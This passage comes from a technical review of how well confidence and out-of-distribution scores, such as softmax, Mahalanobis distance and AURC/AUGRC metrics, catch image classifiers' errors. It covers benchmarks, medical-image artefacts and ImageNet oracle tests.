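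Part of this gain comes from how they measure it. Their two-score version of AURC uses the best pair of thresholds at every level of coverage, chosen on the test images themselves, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. In a fairer test, they fixed the thresholds in advance using CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar source, then replaced CIFAR-10 with handwritten digits. The F1 was 0.244 for softmax alone, 0.249 for ReAct alone and 0.260 for the two together. On ImageNet, adding the Mahalanobis distance to softmax cut AURC by 21% when the new classes were very different from the familiar ones, but by only 6% (from 0.241 to 0.226) when they were similar.

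## The FD-Shifts benchmark: ranking scores by the errors they catch

Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors, using only small images, and judged them by the errors they caught. Jaeger and colleagues ran a broader comparison, called FD-Shifts, of scores from all four research fields that aim to catch a classifier's failures. They first had to decide how to measure success, because they found three faults in the existing tests.

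### What was wrong with the existing tests

One fault is that each field's measures cannot fairly compare all the scores. Researchers on misclassification detection usually report the AUROC for failures, which is a fair comparison only if every score is tested on the same errors. Many scores require a change to the network's training, which changes the errors the network makes. A change that makes the network worse may add mistakes that are easy to spot, and so raise the AUROC. Researchers on uncertainty use measures that need probabilities, which excludes scores that are distances. Jaeger and colleagues therefore require a single measure that works for any score and accounts for the score's effect on the classifier.

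The second requirement is a varied set of shifts, because existing tests covered few of the ways a classifier goes wrong. OOD researchers tested almost only on new classes, and the other fields almost only on ordinary test images. Hardly anyone had tried these scores on shifts such as scans from a new hospital, although robustness researchers had already published many datasets of that kind.

The remaining fault is that outlier labels don't always match wrong answers. If a classifier's errors matter, a test should use those errors.

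### How AURC works

Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, as their measure. Suppose a classifier labels five images, and its answers, sorted from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The system first accepts only the top answer, then the top two, and so on.

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Wrong among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
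| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 0.40 |

AURC is the average of the last column, about 0.197. Jaeger and colleagues join the points with straight lines, which makes little difference with thousands of images. A random score would average 0.40, the classifier's overall error rate. A score that put both wrong answers last would get 0.13, the best possible with two errors in five. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of the error rate among accepted answers if someone picks the coverage at random.

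If a better classifier makes only one error and the score ranks that error last, the first four error rates are 0 and the fifth is 0.2, so AURC is 0.04. With perfect ranking, the AUROC for failures is 1 for both classifiers, but AURC is lower for the better one because it makes fewer errors.

ConfidNet trains an extra module to estimate how much probability the network gives to the true class. The paper that introduced it reported that it beat a score that runs the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the softmax outputs. On CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues also found that ConfidNet had the higher AUROC, 0.889 against 0.875. But the averaging gave a more accurate classifier, 75.5% against 73.3%, and a better AURC, 67.0 against 72.7 (lower is better, and AURC figures here and below are multiplied by 1,000).

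### Leaving out familiar errors

For tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues made a special rule that removes the familiar images the classifier gets wrong, leaving only correctly classified familiar images and new-class images. Anomaly benchmarks reward a score for accepting the misclassified images. Counting these images as errors to catch would fix that problem, but the result would then mix the ability to catch misclassified familiar images with the ability to detect new classes, and Jaeger and colleagues wanted these tests to focus on new classes.

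The removal changed some rankings a great deal. For example, the abstention score from DeepGamblers, which trains a network with an extra option to abstain, ranked first of twelve scores by AUROC under the usual protocol and eighth after the removal. This test used new classes from iWildCam, a collection of wild-animal photographs from automatic cameras.

Accuracy still affects the result indirectly. The CIFAR-100 test starts with 9,000 familiar images and 10,000 new-class images from CIFAR-10. About 6,760 of the familiar images remain in the test for a network with 75.1% accuracy, and about 8,240 remain for one with 91.6%. New-class images therefore make up 60% of the weaker network's test and 55% of the stronger one's.

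The rule makes sense for studying new classes in isolation. It is less suitable for predicting how well a deployed system will perform, because such a system also makes mistakes on familiar inputs.

### The datasets and the scores

The six training datasets in FD-Shifts are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (the house numbers), iWildCam, BREEDS (ImageNet photographs sorted into 13 broad categories) and CAMELYON (tissue images). Jaeger and colleagues tested the classifiers on ordinary images and on several kinds of shifted images. Some had one of 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Others showed an unfamiliar variety of a known class, such as an unseen breed of animal or tissue from another hospital. Others belonged to new classes, which ranged from similar ones (CIFAR-10 for a network trained on CIFAR-100) to pictures of a completely different kind.

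They compared twelve scores on convolutional networks and nine on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, which was already pretrained on ImageNet. The scores included maximum softmax probability, the largest logit, several scores based on randomly switching off parts of the network, ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and, for the transformer only, the Mahalanobis distance. They did not test energy, but the largest logit is closely related to it.

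### No method consistently beat softmax

The main conclusion is that no published method beat maximum softmax probability across a realistic range of failures. The table shows the transformer's results for that score and for the Mahalanobis distance.

| Training data | Test | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Ordinary images | 86.1 | 188 |
| iWildCam | New classes | 267 | 360 |
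| BREEDS | Unseen varieties | 105 | 159 |
| CAMELYON | New hospital | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| SVHN | Ordinary images | 4.02 | 5.21 |
| SVHN | New classes from CIFAR-10 | 52.7 | 48.8 |

On ordinary iWildCam images, the accepted answers had an average error rate of 8.6% with softmax and 18.8% with the Mahalanobis distance. On house numbers mixed with CIFAR-10 images, the Mahalanobis distance had the lower error rate. Over the whole benchmark, it did worse than softmax on all 12 tests without new classes and better on 8 of the 11 tests with them.

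The gap on the SVHN test looks small, but most of both figures is unavoidable. New-class images make up 29% of that test, and any system must accept them eventually as coverage rises to 100%. For an overall error rate $r$, the best possible AURC is

$$r + (1-r)\ln(1-r),$$

which comes to about 47 here. Softmax is about six points above this limit and the Mahalanobis distance only two. The limit varies with the error rate, so AURC figures from different rows of the table can't be compared directly.

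In Jaeger and colleagues' table, the Mahalanobis distance on the transformer had the lowest AURC of all nine scores in three of the four tests where the new classes resemble the familiar ones. Yet they write that OOD methods lose their advantage in such tests, with only one exception, the Mahalanobis distance on SVHN.

In the main conclusion, "softmax" covers two scores, the plain one and the average over random runs, which can differ widely. For the transformer on tissue from a new hospital, the plain score got 62.5 and the averaged one 304, largely because the network behind the averaged score was only 60.5% accurate there, against 83.4% for the other. Some methods also beat softmax on individual datasets. On ordinary CAMELYON images, DeepGamblers' abstention score got 4.08 on a convolutional network, compared with 10.1 for plain softmax. At a new hospital, however, DeepGamblers got 218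 and softmax 143. Nothing else was reliably better than softmax, which is a poor result for methods whose inventors promised safer deployment, but it doesn't mean that softmax is always best.

### A rounding fault

Rounding had also made softmax look weaker than it was. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so if the top class's logit is far enough ahead of the others, its probability rounds to exactly 1. In a two-class network, a lead of 18 leaves the other class a probability of about 0.000000015, and a lead of 30 leaves it far less. Both top probabilities round to 1 at 32 bits, so the score no longer ranks one answer above the other, but they remain distinct at 64 bits.

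Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem after storing logits at 16 bits to save disk space. The results for the transformer on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Precision | Images affected by rounding | AUROC for failures | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92% | 0.693 | 7.61 |
| 32-bit | 82% | 0.859 | 3.48 |
| 64-bit | 2% | 0.949 | 0.95 |

The network gives the same answers in each row, with 98.8% accuracy, but the fault was large enough to change which score ranked higher. The Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't pass through softmax, had an AUROC of 0.904 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It would beat the softmax score computed at 32 bits, the default setting, but loses to the one computed at 64 bits.

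Rounding to 32 bits harmed convolutional networks much less than the transformer. On CIFAR-10, it affected only 1.5% of images and left the AUROC at 0.937. The transformer was more accurate and more confident, so many more of its probabilities were rounded to 1. Earlier papers that compared a new detector with softmax on a vision transformer may therefore have beaten a baseline weakened by rounding. Using 64-bit numbers or dividing the logits by a constant before applying softmax fixes the problem.

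### Correcting AURC

Two years later, members of the same group found a fault in AURC, the measure they had recommended. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show that a few very confident mistakes can dominate it. If the top-ranked answer is wrong, it contributes an error rate of 1 when the system accepts one answer, 1/2 when it accepts two, 1/3 when it accepts three, and so on. In a test with 1,000 answers, that error adds nearly 11 times as much to AURC as an error ranked 500th.

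AURC can rank the worse system first. Suppose network X gets seven of ten answers right, and its errors rank 1st, 9th and 10th from most to least confident. Network Y gets six right, and its errors rank 4th, 6th, 7th and 8th. X is more accurate and has the better AUROC for detecting failures, 0.67 against 0.63. But Y has the better AURC, 0.256 against 0.324, where lower is better.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the number accepted. They call the result the generalized risk, and the area under its curve AUGRC. With accuracy $a$ and $\mathrm{AUROC}_f$ for failures, it is

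$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

The second term is what remains when the ranking is perfect. Better accuracy or better ranking always lowers the total if the other stays the same. X now gets 0.115 and Y 0.170, so the better system, X, has the lower total. An error ranked first counts only twice as much as one ranked in the middle.

In a real case on CIFAR-10, DeepGamblers' abstention score had a worse AURC than a score based on random runs, even though its network was more accurate and its ranking was better. The network made 446 errors, and a few confident ones caused most of the harm to the AURC. Traub and colleagues found ambiguous or wrongly labelled images among the most confident mistakes, so some of the "errors" may have been sensible answers.

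Traub and colleagues applied the correction to the FD-Shifts results for the convolutional networks. On ordinary test images, the three best scores changed on five of the six datasets, but still no score consistently beat softmax. The rescoring left out the transformer and the Mahalanobis distance. Putting the accuracies and AUROCs from FD-Shifts into the formula gives about 64 for softmax and 109 for the Mahalanobis distance on ordinary iWildCam images (all figures multiplied by 1,000). On SVHN with CIFAR-10, the figures are about 46 and 43, so the reversal doesn't depend on the flaw in AURC.

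Very confident mistakes are still worrying, because a clinic that accepts only the most confident tenth of answers will see all of those mistakes and few others. Traub and colleagues recommend using the ordinary error rate among accepted answers to judge a system at a fixed threshold, and AUGRC to compare methods in general. If some levels of coverage are irrelevant to an application, they suggest measuring the area only over the relevant levels.

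Researchers now use both AURC and AUGRC. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on abstention in scientific reasoning, reports AURC along with the error rates at 80% and 90% coverage. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses AUGRC and averages it over every possible order of tied answers. It also warns that on a finite test set, the method of computing the area can change which of two systems ranks higher.

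### Scoring familiar errors and unfamiliar inputs together

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues keep the familiar errors that FD-Shifts removes from its new-class tests. Their system accepts an input only if its scores for familiarity and for trust in the answer both pass their thresholds. Coverage is the share of *familiar* inputs accepted. The error rate, or risk, is

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{wrong familiar inputs accepted} + \text{unfamiliar inputs accepted}}{\text{all inputs accepted}}.$$

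They call the two-score AURC DS-AURC. It uses the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage. They also report DS-F1, the best F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. Its precision is the share of accepted inputs that are both familiar and correctly classified, and its recall is the number of those accepted inputs divided by the number of all familiar inputs.

Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten familiar images right and is also shown five unfamiliar ones. A pair of thresholds accepts seven of the correct answers, one of the wrong ones and one unfamiliar image. Coverage is 80%, risk is 2/9, precision is 7/9 and recall is 7/10, which gives an F1 of 0.74. Recall can't rise above the classifier's accuracy, here 0.8, so a weak classifier limits DS-F1 however good the scores are.

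The table shows AURC for a network trained on CIFAR-100. The similar classes come from CIFAR-10 and another collection of everyday objects, and the very different images include digits and textures.

| Score | Similar classes, alone | Similar classes, with softmax | Very different, alone | Very different, with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 203 | | 368 | |
| Energy | 206 | 198 | 346 | 342 |
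| ReAct | 214 | 200 | 336 | 331 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 340 | 202 | 465 | 355 |
| GRAM | 536 | 201 | 549 | 313 |

GRAM has the worst AURC of the five when used alone, but on very different images it is the best score to combine with softmax. Apparently a score can be a good partner if it catches the errors softmax misses, even if it is useless for catching other errors. All the figures for combinations with softmax are optimistic because they use the thresholds that turned out to work best.

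Softmax does well as a single score in most of these tests. On ImageNet with similar new classes, its AURC of 241 was the lowest (best) of 19 scores, including several designed to combine both kinds of information. With very different images, one other score was slightly better, at 93 against 98. On CIFAR-100, softmax was within about 2% of the best score for similar classes but about 10% behind ReAct for very different images. This fits FD-Shifts, where the detectors also did best on new classes and poorly elsewhere.

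Li and colleagues also support softmax with a comparison that is no evidence for or against it. They report that a system combining two scores does much worse when it uses softmax to assess familiarity and a detector called VIM to assess the answer than when it uses them the other way round. For similar classes, AURC rises from 198 to 673. But the system accepts an input only if both scores pass, so swapping their roles can't change which inputs it accepts, and the difference must come from a fault in the calculation.

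Better training helped more than adding a detector in most of these tests. Li and colleagues also propose SURE+, a training recipe that blends images and, like Zhu and colleagues' methods, favours flat minima. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 81.7%. With softmax as the only score, AURC fell to 173 for similar classes, lower than any two-score result on the original network. For very different images, it fell to 314, about the same as softmax with GRAM.

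Thresholds are a bigger obstacle in practice than one would expect from these averages. When Li and colleagues carried thresholds over from CIFAR-10 to handwritten digits, softmax and ReAct together had an F1 of 0.260, compared with 0.319 at the best thresholds for the digits. That loss is several times larger than the gain from using two scores instead of one. Jaeger and colleagues had a similar problem with ConfidNet on CIFAR-100. Their threshold, meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 15%, worked on ordinary test images but began to fail as they corrupted the images more strongly.

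### When there is no classifier to be wrong

Anomaly benchmarks are still useful. Jaeger and colleagues exempt anomaly detection where there is no defined task and perhaps no labels. For example, a factory might have thousands of photographs of sound parts and want a warning when a part looks different. Without a classifier there are no wrong answers to rank, so AURC and AUGRC can't be calculated. The factory cares about the outlier label itself, so the right test is how well a detector tells sound parts from defective ones.

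A separate test can also be useful when someone wants to know something about a classifier's inputs other than whether it will get them wrong. For example, a hospital may want to know when a new scanner starts sending images, so that staff can label a sample and measure the classifier's accuracy on it. A detector that flags every image from the scanner succeeds at this even if the classifier gets them all right. Its score on an anomaly benchmark is relevant, provided the benchmark contains the kind of change the hospital expects. If the hospital also wants to use the detector to decide which diagnoses a doctor should check, it needs a second test that uses the classifier's errors as labels.

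## Medical images: when an artefact makes the model more confident

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, tested how well detectors find unfamiliar images and wrong diagnoses on the same medical networks. They used two public collections, one of skin photographs and one of breast ultrasound scans. Some of the photographs contain a ruler, and some of the scans contain an annotation. Both are artefacts, meaning visible features that have no bearing on the diagnosis.

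The networks trained only on images without artefacts, so the images with artefacts served as the OOD inputs. This is covariate shift, because an artefact such as a ruler doesn't change the correct label. The skin collection had 1,403 photographs without a ruler and 250 with one, and the task was to classify whether each showed a nevus (a common mole). The ultrasound collection had 552 clean scans and 228 with annotations, classed as normal, benign or malignant. Anthony and Kamnitsas held back a tenth of the clean images for testing and trained five copies each of ResNet18 and VGG16.

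They also made a second version of each of the 478 artefact images by covering the artefact with pixels from elsewhere in the same picture. If a network's answer differs between the two versions, the artefact probably changed the diagnosis, though the repair itself could also have changed the answer. They didn't use a generative model for the repairs because it might have added a new artefact or changed the correct label.

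### Why a ruler can raise confidence

Detectors that use softmax rely on the network being less confident when the input is unfamiliar. Anthony and Kamnitsas show two skin photographs with rulers where VGG16 was highly confident anyway. The ruler changed the model's prediction from wrong to right in one photograph and from right to wrong in the other.

The examples show that an artefact can raise the model's confidence, but not how often it does. The AUROC figures give a rough idea of the overall effect. With ResNet18, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.493 for telling ruler photographs from clean ones, so a ruler photograph was about as likely as a clean one to get the higher top probability. But this compares photographs of different moles, so it can't show how often a ruler raised the confidence for a particular mole.

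One possible cause is a correlation in the training data. If fine parallel lines happen to be more common in one class of training photographs, the network may learn to treat them as evidence for that class, even if they have no medical meaning. A ruler has many such lines, so it can raise that class's logit even though the network has never seen a ruler.

Anthony and Kamnitsas also cite a theoretical result about networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. Far enough from the training data, the logits of such a network change linearly, so one class's lead over the others usually keeps growing and its softmax probability approaches 1. This seems a less likely explanation for the model's higher confidence when an image contains a ruler, because a ruler covers only part of the image and can't be brighter or darker than the pixel format allows.

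### Finding the artefact and finding the errors

Anthony and Kamnitsas tested 12 confidence-based detectors, which use the network's output layer, and 4 feature-based detectors, which use only activations from earlier layers. The table gives the AUROC of 6 of these 16 detectors on ResNet18.

| Detector | Skin: finding rulers | Skin: right from wrong | Ultrasound: finding annotations | Ultrasound: right from wrong |
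|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Energy | 0.485 | 0.636 | 0.576 | 0.698 |
| DICE (energy with some output weights removed) | 0.685 | 0.678 | 0.580 | 0.709 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 0.807 | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.539 |
| GRAM | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.636 | 0.514 |

The Mahalanobis distance was much better than softmax at finding artefacts and worse at finding errors. The same was true with VGG16, where the distance had an AUROC of 0.725 for artefacts in both collections. For errors, its AUROC was 0.578 on skin images and 0.522 on ultrasound images, compared with 0.620 and 0.624 for softmax.

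The evidence is stronger for ultrasound, where the distance was barely better than chance at predicting errors. For skin photographs on ResNet18, softmax was ahead by only 0.019. The test set had about 140 clean photographs and 250 with rulers, so I wouldn't be surprised if that lead disappeared in another sample.

A single score can improve on softmax at both tasks, as DICE did on ResNet18. On VGG16, DICE was better than softmax at finding rulers but worse at finding errors in the skin photographs. Its results are also upper bounds, because Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned it on OOD images.

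One objection is that they applied the Mahalanobis distance to an early layer, where simple patterns such as ruler markings are easiest to detect, while signs of a wrong diagnosis might appear only in later layers. They report that the distance predicted errors poorly at every layer they tried, but don't show those results.

None of the 16 detectors was good at finding errors. The best score in the study was 0.709, while Hendrycks and Gimpel reported 0.93 for softmax on CIFAR-10. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) had already compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, and none consistently beat softmax. FD-Shifts found the same with mostly non-medical images.

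### Right only because of the ruler

Anthony and Kamnitsas then used softmax and the Mahalanobis distance as filters for VGG16, rejecting any image whose score fell on the wrong side of a threshold. Filtering with softmax made the accepted diagnoses more accurate but hardly changed the proportion of accepted images that contained artefacts. Among those artefact images, the share that VGG16 got right only because of the artefact went up.

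These diagnoses are correct, so they count as successes when we calculate the AUROC for failures. Anthony and Kamnitsas think this makes softmax look more trustworthy than it is. A model that relies on rulers could give wrong answers if another clinic places them beside different kinds of mole. That is a reasonable worry, although it concerns future errors rather than errors in the test.

The Mahalanobis distance removed more of the artefact images. But for both clean and artefact images, the diagnoses it accepted could be less accurate than the unfiltered set. A hospital that installed this detector to prevent wrong diagnoses could end up with a higher error rate among the diagnoses it kept.

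### Ink the colour of a lesion

The Mahalanobis distance doesn't find all artefacts equally well either. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, a later paper by Anthony, Kamnitsas and two colleagues, tests whether an artefact is easier to detect when it looks like the region of interest, the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts and often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the game. People are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching.

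The clearest experiment used chest X-rays. The researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear as bright regions, and added a small square to each test image. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 0.063 lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the heart in the training images and trained new networks, the AUROC was instead 0.043 lower for the brightest squares. In both cases, squares closer in brightness to the heart were easier to detect. This is surprising because researchers usually assume that an input is harder to detect the more it resembles the training data.

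The experiment on skin photographs varied the colour of the artefacts, which were ink marks and colour charts. The average lesion is reddish brown, so red, orange and yellow artefacts counted as similar to it, while black, green, blue, purple and grey or white ones counted as dissimilar. The figures below are AUROCs for detecting the artefacts with ResNet18.

| Detector | Ink, similar colour | Ink, dissimilar colour | Charts, similar colour | Charts, dissimilar colour |
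|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.575 | 0.554 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.954 |
| KNN | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| FeatureNorm (size of the activations) | 0.751 | 0.529 | 0.624 | 0.581 |

When the colour was dissimilar, the AUROC, averaged over ink and charts, fell by 0.071 for feature-based detectors and 0.015 for confidence-based ones. Part of the difference may be that most confidence-based detectors were poor at finding charts of any colour, so their AUROC had less room to fall. For ink of dissimilar colours, though, softmax outperformed the Mahalanobis distance.

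The gap for ink is large, but *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* reports in its supplement that only 22 photographs had red ink alone, compared with 2,342 in the dissimilar colours. Training 25 copies of each network doesn't make up for having so few red examples. The researchers also picked each detector's best settings, including which layer to read, separately for each type of artefact. At one layer, the effect of ink colour on the Mahalanobis distance disappeared.

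The charts provide better evidence, with 947 photographs of charts in similar colours and 1,186 in dissimilar ones, but the AUROC gap for the Mahalanobis distance is only 0.013. To check that colour was responsible, the researchers recoloured the charts and changed nothing else in the photographs. Turning the similar charts black lowered the AUROC from 0.967 to 0.938, and giving the dissimilar ones the colour of a lesion raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. Colour therefore has an effect, but a modest one for charts.

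The weakness matters because these artefacts cause errors. In a talk on *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, the researchers reported that ResNet18 was 90.8% accurate on familiar skin photographs and 74.3% accurate on out-of-distribution ones. Purple ink lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points and black ink by 9, and both colours belong to the group that feature-based detectors were worse at detecting.

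### What the detector inherits from the network

A detector built on a network's features might miss whatever the network learned to ignore. The X-ray experiment is consistent with this, since changing how the hearts looked changed which squares the detector missed.

The researchers propose a slightly different explanation. They found the directions in which the training images' features varied most, and measured how well each one separated artefacts of similar colours from dissimilar ones. Directions with more variance tended to separate the colours better (a rank correlation of 0.47). The Mahalanobis distance gives these directions little weight, so the network's features can respond strongly to the ink without the detector giving the image a high score.

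Their remedy supports this explanation. They took the five directions that best separated the two groups of colours and removed them from the features before computing the distance. If the columns of $U$ are those directions, the new features are

$$h_\perp(x) = (I - UU^\top)\,h(x).$$

The researchers used colour charts to choose which directions to remove from the features, then tested the result on ink. The AUROC rose from 0.636 to 0.758 for ink of dissimilar colours and stayed almost the same, at 0.775, for red ink. Removing directions can't add information, so the original features already contained enough to detect the dissimilar colours with an AUROC of 0.758. The detector took its pattern of variation from the network, and its formula made poor use of the information in the features.

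The remedy needs example artefacts to find the directions, and removing 20 directions instead of five brought the AUROC below 0.5. The remedy also made one detector, XOOD-M, worse on both groups. Randomly changing the colours of the training images was less reliable. Strong changes raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC for both groups of ink but left a gap of 0.12 between them, and they lowered the network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. The researchers measured how well these remedies help to find artefacts, not whether they help to find wrong diagnoses.

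The classifier's features can't explain the whole effect, because Deep SVDD and Foreign Patch Interpolation, which train their own networks without using the classifier, also did worse on dissimilar colours. The photographs themselves may be partly responsible. For example, black ink could look like the dark hairs common in pictures of skin.

### Is it worth combining the scores?

Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both kinds of score. When they applied the Mahalanobis filter and then the softmax filter to VGG16, the remaining diagnoses were more accurate and artefacts influenced fewer of them. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) had already combined softmax scores with feature-based scores to reject both errors and unfamiliar inputs, although Anthony and Kamnitsas believed they were the first to demonstrate the benefit.

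The two filters together also rejected more images than either did alone. A stricter softmax threshold would also reject more images and probably raise the accuracy. Showing that the Mahalanobis distance helps to catch errors would require comparing the pair with softmax alone when both reject the same number of images. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that a second score added little when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. The gain may also be small for skin photographs with a ruler, since they mostly resemble ordinary skin photographs.

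The case for two scores is stronger if the hospital also wants to withhold diagnoses that depend on a ruler, including correct ones. Softmax did little to remove artefact images, so the hospital needs another way to remove them.

The second score can come from a model other than the classifier. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) studied classifiers for recordings of brain activity. They altered the recordings in ways that could happen by accident in a clinic, such as swapping channels or using the wrong sampling rate. Scores from the classifier mostly failed to detect the changes. Scores from a separate generative model, trained to model the recordings without using any diagnoses, did considerably better. Both kinds of score helped predict where the classifier would be accurate, and Bomatter and Gouk recommend combining them.

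A generative model may also be less sensitive to the colour of an artefact. Of the 40 detectors in the Invisible Gorilla experiments, only one, a diffusion model that reconstructs the image, did no worse on dissimilar colours than on similar ones in all three skin tests. It took almost five seconds per image, compared with about 12 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis distance.

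## ImageNet tests of whether the features hold the needed information

The ink experiment on skin photographs showed that a detector's formula can leave information in the features unused. A detector can also fail because the network never computed the information. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues try to measure both problems on networks trained on ImageNet.

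*Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an ICML position paper, presents a version of the argument that detecting unfamiliar inputs with a classifier's features or logits is a mistake from the start, because training a classifier to tell its own classes apart doesn't require it to learn what separates them from everything else.

### The oracle test

Li and colleagues estimated the best result any detector could get from a network's features by training a linear classifier to tell the features of ImageNet photographs from those of an unfamiliar source, then measuring its AUROC on images it hadn't seen. They call this classifier the Oracle because it learns from labelled examples of the unfamiliar source, which a real detector doesn't have.

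The networks were ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD (the new classes that Yang and colleagues checked by hand), Textures and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The Oracle couldn't cleanly separate the groups on the harder sources.

The Oracle is a linear classifier, so a nonlinear method could do better with the same features. Li and colleagues' description of the Oracle's shortfall, 1 minus its AUROC, as irreducible is therefore too strong. Suppose there are two features, and the familiar inputs cluster around a point while the unfamiliar ones form a ring around it. No straight line separates the two groups, so the Oracle's AUROC is about 0.5, but distance from the centre separates them perfectly.

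The Oracle can also perform misleadingly well because it learns whatever distinguishes two collections of images, which may include how people framed or cropped the pictures. This is less of a worry for ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from the larger ImageNet collection.

### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues then investigated why the Mahalanobis distance does worse than the Oracle. They ran a principal component analysis on the features of the familiar and unfamiliar images together. This analysis finds the directions in which the features vary most. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the distance its best AUROC. This also requires the unfamiliar images, so it can help explain the gap but can't be used as a detector in practice.

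Let $A_{\text{all}}$ be the AUROC of the distance on all features, $A_{\text{best}}$ its AUROC on the chosen directions and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the Oracle's. The total error splits into three parts:

$$1-A_{\text{all}} = \underbrace{(1-A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{best}}-A_{\text{all}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{best}})}_{\text{other}}.$$

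With made-up values of 0.70, 0.82 and 0.90, the total error of 0.30 consists of 0.10 from indistinguishable features, 0.12 from irrelevant ones and 0.08 from other causes.

Keeping only the chosen directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformers, the increase closed nearly all of the gap to the Oracle.

A calculation shows how much irrelevant directions can hurt detection. Suppose a network has 768 features, as ViT-B/16 does, and for familiar inputs they are independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Unfamiliar inputs are the same except that one feature has a mean of 3. A linear classifier that uses only that feature has an AUROC of 0.98. The Mahalanobis distance adds up the squares of all 768 features. The shift raises that sum by 9 on average, but the sum's standard deviation among familiar inputs is about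 39, so the AUROC is only 0.56. With 32 features, including the shifted one, it would be about 0.76.

### Nobody knows the right directions in advance

The best directions depend on where the unfamiliar images come from. For ViT-S/16, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD made the distance better at detecting ImageNet-OOD but considerably worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. Li and colleagues also tried Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, two detectors that use only familiar images to determine which directions to discount. These detectors did better than the plain distance on the ResNets, but about as well or worse on the transformers.

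Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to this work, describes it as complementary and offers a short proof of why the detector can't find the right direction. Suppose unfamiliar inputs shift the average features by a vector $\Delta$ and leave their covariance $\Sigma$ unchanged. For a single bell-shaped cluster of familiar inputs, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance then depends only on the length

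$$\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta \rVert.$$

The AUROC doesn't depend on the direction of the shift. In the example with 768 features, it is 0.56 whichever feature moves by 3. But a classifier trained on unfamiliar examples can learn which feature moved.

Balachandran also measured the gap on smaller images, using a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and shown CIFAR-10. A linear classifier given the true labels separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.953, while the better of the Mahalanobis distance and KNN reached 0.635 on the same features.

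Another of Balachandran's experiments kept the network and its features fixed and changed only the detector's reference images. The images treated as "unfamiliar" came from a class that the network had trained on. When the reference images included that class, the better detector's AUROC ranged from 0.25 to 0.78 over 20 settings. After Balachandran removed the class from the reference images, it ranged from 0.81 to 1.00. The linear classifier was nearly perfect in both cases. A poor detector score is therefore weak evidence that the features lack information.

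Some of the loss that Li and colleagues blame on irrelevant features may also be easier to fix than they suggest. In another test, they gradually replaced the covariance matrix of ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which gives every direction equal weight, and the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. A developer could use equal weights without knowing anything about the unfamiliar source, but would still need some reason to prefer them.

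### Larger networks

A larger network trained on more varied images should learn more features, and some of them may help with classes it wasn't trained to label. Li and colleagues tested twelve networks, the largest of which, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, was trained on 142 million images without labels. Even with its features, the Oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%. The best of six detectors did worse than the Oracle, and much of the difference again came from irrelevant features.

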